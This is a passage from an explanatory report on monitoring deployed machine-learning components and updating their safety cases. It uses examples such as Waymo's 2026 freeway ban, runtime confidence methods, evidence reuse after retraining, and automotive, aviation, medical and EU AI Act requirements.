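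The problem came to light when researchers compared the model's output with patients' eventual diagnoses. They did not publish their results until June 2021, some 20 months after the last of the hospital stays. Other hospitals with the software could repeat the comparison on their own patients, but nobody outside Epic could recompute the company's figures, because the model and the patient records behind them were private.

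The study does not show that the model's performance had declined. It may have been this poor at Michigan from the first day, because the patients, the treatment or the definition of sepsis differed from those in Epic's data. A hospital can distinguish a decline from poor performance from the start only if it measures performance on its own patients when it installs the model.

### Waymo's record in 2026

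Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has far more field data than most operators of learned components. In November 2026, *Fortune* reported on the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June of that year, in which Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. According to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company also reports 95% fewer serious crashes.

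In the same month, the public learned that California had banned the cars from its freeways. When Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, its staff told Baron for *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that collisions there would be more severe and that construction and police activity could differ from those on city streets.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
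| November 2025 | Freeway rides begin |
| April and May 2026 | Cars repeatedly fail to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California |
| May 2026 | Waymo pauses freeway rides |
| June 2026 | It recalls nearly 3,900 cars and reports more than a dozen incursions |
| July 2026 | Freeway rides resume |
| 5 November 2026 | Three cars enter an active construction closure on Route 101 |
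| 6 November 2026 | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November 2026 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles bans driverless freeway operation |

The dates come from Potter, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* and Kelety's (2026) *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The California DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed out that the November incidents came after corrective work that had followed similar incidents in May. Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries, and it also suspended freeway rides in other states.

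The signals were individual incidents, and passengers, police or bystanders saw some of them. A couple told CBS News that their car had driven through a construction zone in May with police in pursuit, and a video of the November encounter with the police spread widely before the ban became public. Rao and colleagues report a workshop participant's worry that incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage. If a car drives into an empty closure at 3 a.m., there may be no witnesses, and if its software did not recognise the closure, its log may record ordinary road.

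The first cluster came to light about five months after freeway rides began. The failure recurred within about four months of the rides resuming, and the ban followed six days later.

Waymo's other recalls also concerned particular situations. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 vehicles because some had passed school buses with flashing red lights. The recall came about three months after one such incident in September, which had led to a federal investigation. The company also recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because some had driven into standing water.

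Outsiders can check part of this record. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). That supports the trend but does not reproduce the comparison with human drivers, which also depends on which drivers and roads are treated as comparable. Outsiders can count the reported incursions into construction zones, but to calculate a rate they would also need the number of closures that the cars handled correctly, which only Waymo can count.

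### A good average and an unsafe behaviour

The falling crash rate is consistent with the ban, because a few incursions into construction zones would hardly change an average over 270 million miles, even if they caused injuries. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars had 180, which is 82% fewer. If 15 incursions had each injured someone, the total would have been 195, still 80.5% fewer. An incursion that injures nobody is not included in the injury count.

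The average also describes a different risk from the one that worried the regulator. Road workers behind cones depend on every car to recognise the closure, and fewer collisions at city junctions do not make them safer. How often cars enter closures measures that danger better than how often they have hit someone so far, because whether an incursion injures someone depends partly on where the workers happen to be standing.

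Cars in a fleet also share their software. A human driver who misreads a closure usually makes an individual mistake, but when three Waymo cars entered the same closure, they were probably repeating a single error. Every car with that software may make the same error at a similar closure, so the number of dangerous situations can grow with the fleet while the crash rate per mile continues to fall.

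## How should results from operation change the safety case?

Waymo's crash rate supports the claim that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers would, but each drive into a construction closure is evidence against the claim that they recognise closed roads. If the safety case states these claims separately, engineers can withdraw one without withdrawing the other. In a dynamic safety case, engineers link each claim to measurements from operation, so that a bad result flags the claim it concerns and any parts of the case that depend on it.

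### Linking claims to measurements

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, credit Denney, Pai and Habli with coining the term "dynamic safety case". The links can attach to assumptions as well as claims. Suppose the argument for the pedestrian detector claims an overall miss rate of at most 3% and assumes that 10% of the pedestrians it meets are crossing at night. If the fleet's records show that the share is 30%, the network that is weak in the dark misses 5.7% overall. The failed assumption casts doubt on the claim about the miss rate and every claim above it, up to the claim that the car is acceptably safe. Claims about stopping distance or intact weights do not depend on the assumption, so their evidence is still valid.

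According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the safety-case method *Assurance 2.0* treats a claim marked with an unresolved doubt as unsupported, along with every claim above it. An unsupported claim may still be true, and no manufacturer could take its fleet out of service over every open question. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes sorting claims into valid, invalid and uncertain after a change, then renewing the evidence in an order based on its cost and how critical the claim is.

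Measurements can reveal a growing risk before an accident happens. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives an invented example of an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position on the runway. A safety mechanism is meant to disengage the network when the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. The mechanism worked in 24 of 32 flight tests (75%).

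The operator then lets the aircraft stray further before the mechanism acts, to free the runway sooner. The aircraft breaks the original requirement in 4 of the next 10 taxi operations. Adding these results to the old ones lowers the mechanism's estimated reliability to 71% and raises the estimated probability of running off the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. When the operator also delays emergency braking, the estimated probability rises to 24 in 100,000, 15 times the approved level, although no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margin during operation that looks safe "practical drift".

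### An indicator for the pedestrian detector

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators. Each one is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. An invented indicator for the pedestrian detector could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At night, the detector misses at most 0.5% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
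| Measurement | Misses in a random sample of recorded night encounters, which people label |
| Window | 2,000 encounters over four weeks |
| Threshold | 20 misses |
| First response | Lower the speed limit at night and find the cause within two weeks |
| If the next window also fails | Stop driving at night |

The window has to be long enough for the threshold to distinguish a real rise in the failure rate from chance. At a miss rate of exactly 0.5%, chance would produce at least 20 misses in about 1 window in 300. If the rate doubles, the indicator has about an even chance of reacting in any one window, and if it triples, the chance is 98%. Denney and Pai's illustrative threshold for the taxiing aircraft is much less selective. It allows two failures in ten operations, so a mechanism that still worked 75% of the time would exceed it in 47% of windows.

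Ratiu and colleagues list responses ranging from driving more slowly, through excluding certain areas, to grounding the fleet. How quickly a company has to act depends on the size of the fleet and how much the risk has grown. They also point out that UL 4600 does not accept relying only on lagging indicators, which count harm or failures after the event. A leading indicator gives an earlier warning. For this car, one could be the number of times a lidar-based safety layer brakes for someone the camera network has not reported.

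Operational records need enough detail to support the claim. In an example from *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four errors", an assessor could not tell how many times the car braked needlessly and how many times it failed to brake. Salako and Muhammad show that even an attempt to use such coarse records cautiously can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. When a monitor intervenes, someone also has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, because a safe stop does not show that stopping was necessary.

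### Updating confidence every ten frames

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes how to adjust the confidence in a claim continuously, rather than apply a yes-or-no threshold. The method uses the belief, disbelief and uncertainty of subjective logic, and the paper's example is a network that detects traffic cones at motorway construction sites.

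1. **Start from the test evidence.** The network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. This gives a belief of 0.956 in the claim about its performance, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The researchers then add some uncertainty for doubts about the data.
2. **Check each frame.** The monitor divides the number of missed cones by the number present within a set distance. A frame in which the network misses half or more is a violation.
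3. **Form an opinion about the indicator every ten frames.** Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. One violation among the ten lowers the belief to 0.75 and gives a disbelief of 0.08.
4. **Add the new evidence to the claim.** This works like adding the ten results to the earlier counts.
5. **Apply a penalty.** The method moves part of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator. Without violations, nothing moves.

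Herd, Heinemann and colleagues ran the detector in the CARLA simulator, which supplied the correct positions of the cones. In one scene, the network missed several cones, probably because they hid one another. Belief in the claim dropped at once and recovered slowly. By the end of the run, it was lower than at the start but more certain. In a stretch without violations, belief rose gradually. A short night-time drive provided too little evidence to remove the uncertainty.

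The penalty is a deliberate departure from Bayesian updating, which would stop after the fourth step. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues reason that a violation calls for prompt action, while its absence is only weak evidence of safety. The table shows how much the penalty changes the belief of 0.956. It leaves out the added uncertainty and assumes that the share of belief moved equals the disbelief in the indicator.

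| Next ten frames | Belief after adding the counts | Belief after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| One violation | 0.956 | 0.876 |
| Ten violations | 0.952 | 0.159 |

With ordinary counting, ten bad frames in a row barely change the confidence, because they are added to 2,440 earlier results. With the penalty, those ten frames, which last a third of a second, remove most of the confidence. That is useful if the network really can no longer detect the cones.

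The drawback is that the result no longer estimates how well the network performs. After a single violation, belief takes about 440 good windows, or two and a half minutes at 30 frames a second, to return to its starting value. Recovery also slows as evidence accumulates, because each good window is then a smaller part of the total, while each violation still removes a twelfth of the belief. If 1 frame in 1,000 were a violation, each in a separate window, belief in the claim would be roughly 1% after a million frames, or about nine hours.

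The number can therefore serve as an alarm, but a safety case should not present it as the probability that a claim is true. A team can estimate that probability from the ordinary counts and use the penalised figure to trigger a response. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest acting only when a drop persists, which avoids repeated switching but loses some of the speed gained from the penalty. Their method also assumes that successive windows are independent, which is doubtful because one hidden cone can affect several in a row.

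### What a quiet indicator can show

When an indicator does not trigger, the claim may be true, or the indicator may be unable to detect that it is false. For example, the cone monitor triggers only when the network misses at least half the cones in a frame. If every frame shows five cones and the network misses two of them, recall has fallen from 96% to 60%, but the monitor never triggers. The method then treats every frame as a success, and confidence in the claim rises.

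In the published pseudocode, frames without cones also count as successes. Ten minutes on an empty road would add 18,000 such frames and raise the belief from 0.956 to 0.995, although no cone had appeared. Skipping empty frames would correct this. The threshold is harder to correct because a stricter one would also react to harmless misses.

A violated indicator means that its claim is false, but Ratiu and colleagues accept the general objection that a claim can also be false when its indicator is not violated. They therefore propose monitoring the indicators themselves with "meta-indicators". One is triggered when an accident happens without any earlier warning from the indicators lower in the argument. Others are triggered when new violations arrive before the team has analysed the previous ones, or when nobody can find a violation's cause. These are sensible checks on a company's process,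 but the first can reveal a gap in the indicators only after an accident. Ratiu and colleagues had not yet validated the approach.

Asking how the indicator would behave if the claim were false gives a better reply. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method's manifesto, calls for assessors to consider how far evidence also supports the opposite claim. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in a claim, and the indicator never raises a false alarm. If it would react to a false claim in 95% of months, one quiet month raises confidence to 99.4%. If it would react in only 20% of months, confidence rises to 91.8%. If it cannot react at all, confidence should stay at 90% however many quiet months go by.

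The team can test an indicator by deleting detections from recorded drives and running it on the altered records. Deleting two in five cone detections would have exposed the cone monitor's weakness in minutes. Such a test covers only failures that someone thought to insert, so a lack of alerts should add little confidence to a claim about unforeseen hazards.

### CUBICS: a separate estimate for each situation

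Evidence from easy conditions can also hide a lack of evidence from hard ones. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain, high wind, night", and keep a separate opinion about the component's performance in each. A new result updates only the opinions for situations in which it may have occurred. If the car is 80% sure that it is in one situation and 20% sure that it is in another, a miss adds 0.8 to the first situation's count of misses and 0.2 to the second's. CUBICS uses ordinary Bayesian counting, without the penalty. It weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs to get an overall figure.

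In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 trials and stayed less certain for rare situations. The researchers then tested an object detector on 10,000 validation images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. The table gives some of the results for detecting people.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
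|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The separate estimates are the useful output because they show that the detector may miss three in four people in fog at dawn or dusk. Neither the pooled figure nor the weighted average shows this. Both are 65.3%, because the weights came from the same images, but the weighted average has 21 times the uncertainty. Herd and colleagues treat the fog result mainly as a reason to collect more data or restrict driving. But if the 22 cases were independent, the true share of people found would probably lie between 10% and 44%. The data therefore already point to a serious weakness, unless most of those people appeared in a few unusual images.

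Estimates for rare situations depend on labelling the conditions correctly. Herd and colleagues moved clear-day results into other situations and found that even small amounts visibly inflated the estimate for fog. With the published counts, moving 1% of the clear-day results to fog would double the estimated share found to 51% and reduce the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.03. Splitting each result between situations can have the same effect if the car always assigns fog a 1% chance on clear days.

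The number of situations is another limit, since ten conditions with two values each already produce 1,024, most of which would have few results or none. CUBICS also never discounts old results, so years of good performance can hide a recent decline. It counts a distant, half-hidden person the same as a visible one nearby, and it does not account for situations that nobody listed.

### Which evidence survives retraining?

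Results from service often lead to a new version of the network, and the team then has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a method by Kokaly and colleagues that marks each part of a safety case as reuse, recheck or revise. After the pedestrian detector is retrained with 2,000 extra images of road workers, the marks could be as follows.

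| Evidence | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and safety requirements | Reuse | The car, its roads and its task are the same |
| Checks of the original images and labels | Reuse | Only the new images need checking |
| Conversion to the car's chip, and self-tests | Recheck | The new weights round differently and give new reference outputs |
| The detector's test results | Revise | They describe the old weights |
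| The monitor's success rate | Revise | The new network may make errors that the monitor misses |

The old version's record on the road is harder to classify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculate its value as evidence with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method uses the least favourable probabilities consistent with them. In their example, the target is at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the old version is 100 times better than that. Its 69 million miles without a death are then just enough to support the claim for that version.

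If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% about 170 million. The 170 million is more than the 69 million that the old version needed, because the strong prior belief was about the old version. It is still less than the roughly 275 million that the 3/p rule would require with no prior belief.

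More miles on the old version can even raise the requirement for the new one, because they make it more likely that the old version was exceptionally safe. That leaves more room for the new one to be worse. Zhao and colleagues point out that an overall trend of improvement does not mean that every update is an improvement. A retrained network's errors can change unpredictably, so 99% confidence that it is at least as safe as the old version would be hard to defend before any new tests.

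Old evidence transfers more easily when only the operating environment changes. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) argue for giving such evidence partial weight. In their example, the same car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. About 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can then replace 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as winter scenarios are added, because they cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous. The calculation does not cover software updates.

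### Full retests and regression tests

A full retest repeats every test on the new network and can reveal errors that the old one did not make. A regression test on known failures only checks whether earlier mistakes have returned. If the detector used to miss 300 road workers and now finds them all, the fix has probably worked, provided the team kept the images of those workers out of the new training data. This result is not evidence of how well the detector finds children or cyclists.

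*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and other physical AI systems, suggests targeted regression tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation for larger ones. It also warns against releasing an update just because its average score has improved. It is hard to decide which changes to a neural network are minor, because adding 2,000 images may be a small change to the data, but retraining can alter every weight.

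Comparing the versions person by person can reveal new misses that the overall miss rate doesn't show. Suppose the old detector missed 300 of 10,000 people, the new one misses 280, and both miss 200 of the same people. The new version then finds 100 people whom the old one missed, but misses 80 whom the old one found. The team has to look at those 80. If most of them were crossing at night, the update may be more dangerous despite missing fewer people overall.

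Rerunning stored images takes little besides computing time, so a team rarely has a good reason to run only the regression tests. Fresh images, track tests and trial driving are expensive, and the team can scale those to the change. It can also release the new version to a few cars first and watch the indicators before updating the rest.

Retesting depends on knowing that the component has changed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that applications often rely on a language model from another company, which may update it without notice. The evidence can then stop being valid even though the product's owner has changed nothing.

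### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows medical device makers to agree some updates with it in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the original device. The maker can then introduce the listed changes without a new marketing submission for each one.

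A plan fixes the tests and pass marks before anyone has seen the new model's results, which makes it harder to choose a favourable test afterwards. The new model still needs retesting. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* explains that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

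Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has been through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also had to show that the new version was not inferior to the old one in particular patient groups, which guards against average performance improving while performance in one group gets worse.

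Small groups weaken that protection. If a group contains 50 patients with the disease and the system detects it in 45, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, plus or minus about 8 percentage points, so a moderate decline could go unnoticed. A plan for frequent updates should also include a supply of new test cases, because a test set becomes less useful each time its results guide development.

Most makers have not used this option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found change plans for 28 (16.7%) of the 168 such devices the agency authorised in 2024. Of these 28 devices, 15 were in radiology.

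A similar plan for the pedestrian detector could allow new training images of people the detector already has to find, but no new roads or higher speeds. It could require a full rerun of the stored tests, a fresh sample of night encounters and a new test of the monitor, and limit how much the miss rate may rise in any listed condition. The plan would cover retraining on new images of road workers, but not the detector's first use on motorways, because the old hazard analysis does not cover a pedestrian in front of a car at 120 km/h.

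## What do standards and regulators require?

A company must obey the law, but standards are usually voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires them. Regulators' guidance describes an approach they would accept. Drafts can still change. The table compares the main documents as they stood in early December 2026. They are generally more specific about monitoring a product in service than about rerunning its tests.

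| Document | Status | Rerunning the evidence | Monitoring in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) | Published, voluntary | Pass and fail criteria for each test | Field data and periodic review of the safety argument |
| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | Published, voluntary | Independent assessment of the safety case | Safety performance indicators |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (functional safety and AI) | Published, information only | Treats repeatable behaviour as the ideal | Describes monitoring and incident feedback |
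| ED-324/ARP6983 (aircraft) | Draft | The installed model has to match its description | No learning in service |
| EASA guidance (aircraft) | Published, not binding | A record of every conversion | Recorded data, compared with target values |
| FDA rules and guidance (US medical devices) | Reporting rules bind, guidance does not | Change plans fix tests in advance | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions |
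| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Test records, and in some cases an outside assessor's own tests | Automatic logs and a monitoring system |
| ETSI TS 104 008 (continuous audits) | Published, voluntary | Repeated measurement, often on new data | Automatic checks against thresholds |

### Road vehicles

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to extend its two car safety standards, which cover malfunctions and functional insufficiencies, to parts that use AI. According to its introduction, uses of AI vary too much and techniques change too fast for detailed process or product requirements, so the document focuses on principles for building a safety argument for each project.

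One clause covers operation, including collecting field data, evaluating new risks and periodically re-evaluating the safety argument. Under the same clause, a retrained system should be validated and approved again before it returns to the road.

ISO/PAS 8800 has no clause devoted to rerunning tests. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, lists the closest requirements. Every test of an AI component needs pass and fail criteria, and developers have to evaluate how differences between the development computer and the target computer could affect safety. The requirements don't specify how many times to repeat a simulator test or how much results may vary between runs. A developer who ran each scenario only once could probably still claim to meet them, even though a single run can miss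 most of the failures.

UL 4600 also lets the developer choose the test methods. It requires independent assessment of the safety case, which gives someone outside the project a reason to request the files, but an assessor can review the argument without rerunning any tests. The standard's main contribution to monitoring is the safety performance indicator.

### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

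Hawkins gives the example of a stop-sign detector that must be right in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The engineers start with the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They calculate the permitted chance of missing any one sign using the number of signs the car is expected to encounter over that distance. They then work out how many frames the car needs to confirm a sign, and how early it must confirm the sign to stop comfortably on a bad road.

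As with the runway warning, the safety argument also needs evidence from complete approaches to signs. If 20 signs each appear in the same number of frames, a detector that finds 19 of them in every frame where they appear and never finds the other one still has a per-frame detection rate of 95%.

Ambiguous wording in a requirement can also lead two testers who run the same test and get identical outputs to disagree about whether a component passed. For example, one requirement is that, where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This probably means that false detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, but read literally, it allows them in up to 99%.

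To be robust, the detector must also keep its overall score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage. This gives 1,728 combinations, and the data must represent every one that can occur. The example starts with about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, but one image of each type in each combination would take more than 74,000.

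The images also come from German roads, but the car is meant for British ones. The team removes signs that Britain doesn't use, merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and adds synthetic images for heavy rain. It creates some of the weather with generative AI, so an assessor repeating the work needs the finished images as well as the program that made them.

People outside the development team then assemble the verification images. The selected model keeps its score up to a level of 0.5 on an artificial haze scale. The requirement includes "high" fog, so the team still has to show how far a driver could see in real fog equivalent to 0.5. Hawkins suggests that findings like this could lead the team to restrict the car to a certain level of fog. The car would then need to measure fog while driving, but the example ends before the operation stage.

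### General functional safety

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called TR 5469, applies to functional safety in any industry. As a technical report, it can inform developers but not set requirements. According to the report, mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

The report's introduction warns that when a component keeps learning in service, its behaviour moves away from the "ideally deterministic and repeatable" behaviour that testers examined, which undermines the evidence for its safety integrity. This supports freezing a network before release, although the report also has sections on drift, monitoring and incident feedback.

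The same committee is drafting TS 22440, a series of technical specifications on this subject. Technical specifications can contain requirements, so the series could set some for developers to meet. Voting closed on 11 April 2026 on a committee draft of the third part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, which gives examples of application.

### Aviation

ED-324, which will also appear as ARP6983, is a joint project of the European standards body EUROCAE and its American partner SAE International. The two bodies had planned to publish it in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and example uses are due in June 2027.

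SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to American regulators, describes the draft standard as of August 2025, when the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not adapt in service. It also excludes anything above level C on aviation's scale, which runs from A, where a failure could cause a crash, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The standard could cover the "No Entry" warning, whose loss has only minor consequences, but not a network that had to land the aircraft by itself.

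EUROCAE's page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". This is misleading for the models in the first issue, because a frozen network can give identical outputs for the same input on a fixed set-up. The difficulty is predicting its outputs for new inputs.

The draft treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and unqualified. This suits a file that doesn't change, but the helicopter-weight estimator could remain qualified after new equipment made its answers wrong, so the operator would need another way to detect the errors.

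EASA's non-binding guidance calls for a record of every conversion between the training computer and the aircraft. It also calls for applicants to decide which data to record in service and to compare them with target values. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, still recommends developing new standards and certification processes specifically for AI.

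### Medical devices in the United States

Most binding duties for American medical devices are general. Manufacturers must run a quality system and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, whether or not the device contains a machine-learning component.

Incident reports are much less likely to reveal a device that misses a few more cancers each year than one that fails visibly, because a doctor may never connect a late diagnosis with the software. In January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI, the FDA recommends that manufacturers who rely on performance monitoring to control a risk describe the monitoring plan in their application. Such guidance isn't binding, and change plans, which come closest to a rule about repeatable tests, are also optional.

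### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers many industries, but its duties on safety evidence fall mainly on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed the term "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This definition would cover a network that stops a lift's doors from closing on someone, but not one that only shortens waiting times.

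For a high-risk system, the Act sets three duties that bear on functional integrity:

- **Logging.** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- **Accuracy.** It must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently over its life cycle. The provider must state the accuracy and how it was measured in the instructions for use.
- **Post-market monitoring.** The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on performance, so that it can evaluate whether the system still complies. The wording is in SpringLex's *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems* (2024).

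None of these duties includes a numerical requirement. A laboratory's blood-cell classifier might be a high-risk system, but the Act doesn't state how many cells technicians should check each week or how large a decline in performance they must be able to detect. If they check too few, the provider can formally comply and still take months to notice that the error rate has doubled. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that providers no longer have to follow a Commission template for their monitoring plans. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) reports that the Commission must still publish guidance on the subject.

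The Act requires technical documentation that includes dated and signed test reports. If a product needs an outside assessor, known as a notified body, and the assessor is not satisfied with the provider's tests, the assessor must run adequate tests itself. The Act does not require training to be repeatable.

The amendment postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Although the monitoring duty is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, it has little to apply to before those dates because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed too.

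The EU AI Act's duties were delayed partly because the standards for complying with them were late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that once the Official Journal lists such a standard, regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding duties. But Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

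Legal 500 also describes an exemption for systems already on the market, which the Act will cover only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. If regulators treat retraining as a significant change, a maker who retrains a network to correct a fault could bring the product under the Act. The exemption would then discourage the updates that monitoring is supposed to prompt.

Most of these duties will not apply directly to the pedestrian detector, because cars have their own approval rules. The same is true of aircraft and, since the amendment, machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment, explains that the Commission must add the Act's requirements on logs, monitoring and serious incidents to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For aviation, the Commission only has to take the Act's technical requirements into account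 when it makes new rules.

### Audits that repeat automatically

A certificate describes a product at the time of the audit. In January 2026, ETSI, one of Europe's three official standards bodies, introduced TS 104 008 for systems that change after the audit (ETSI, 2026). The method turns conformity assessment, the check that a product meets its requirements, into a series of automatic measurements. It is voluntary, and following it does not by itself create a presumption that a product complies with the AI Act.

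Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes the steps, which could look like this for the blood-cell classifier:

1. The provider collects the requirements from laws, standards and contracts, including one for an appropriate level of accuracy.
2. It turns each requirement into something a program can check, such as "at most 2% of cells misclassified in a random sample that technicians have labelled".
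3. A schedule, a software update or a sign of drift triggers a measurement.
4. A program collects the evidence, compares it with the threshold and updates the product's conformity status.
5. If the classifier fails, the provider makes a correction, and the next cycle measures whether it worked.

The provider can judge the results itself or give an outside auditor access to the reports and evidence. Self-assessment is weaker because the same company selects the measurements and thresholds and decides whether the product has passed.

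Even with automation, technicians need to label the random sample. The provider also has to set the thresholds to account for repeated testing, or a sound product will eventually fail a cycle by chance.

Each cycle would be more informative if it also reran a test on stored images. Suppose the classifier's error rate on new samples rises from 1% to 3%. If its outputs on the stored images have not changed, the cause is probably a change in the new samples or their labels. If those outputs have changed, the provider should check the model, the software and the hardware first.

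### Goals or fixed methods?

Goal-based rules state what a developer has to achieve but not how. *Safety Cases Explained* argues that this lets companies choose a strategy that suits their system and adapt the argument when the technology or its risks change, and that it rewards them for developing better safeguards. A rule that prescribes the method can become a barrier. For example, if a rule requires reviewers to trace every decision to a line of code, no neural network can pass, however well it performs.

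Goal-based rules have a weakness in that the developer chooses the measure, the threshold and the evidence, and each choice can change the verdict. For example, one company could report the share of faulty frames that its monitor catches, while a rival with a safer car reports the share of accidents prevented, which may be lower. Regulators would struggle to compare the two, especially small authorities with few specialists. If every company had to run the same test and count failures the same way, outsiders could compare the products and reproduce the results.

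A single fixed limit on missed signs would be too strict for a detector that only backs up an attentive pilot, or too lax for one that has to stop the aircraft. A fixed public test set would also become less useful as developers tuned their networks to it.

ED-324 combines the two approaches. Its process is based on objectives, but the limit at level C is a rule that no safety argument can override. This rule is reasonable while there is little in-service experience, because it limits the harm that an error in a persuasive argument can do.

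Rules could also specify what developers report without specifying how they build or test the product. They could require every developer to state the number of independent trials, the results in each listed condition, the tolerance between runs and the smallest decline that its monitoring can detect within a month. These figures make sense for a car, an aircraft or a blood test. The acceptable error rate would still come from the hazard analysis, but an assessor could see how much evidence there is that the product meets it.

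### Safety cases for frontier AI

The developers of the most capable general-purpose models have started to adopt the idea of a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about it "nascent". On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The company treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult because of the "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability. The guidelines recommend keeping tamper-proof records of what AI agents do during training and using live monitoring that can pause a run, but they do not cover how a company deploys the finished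 model.
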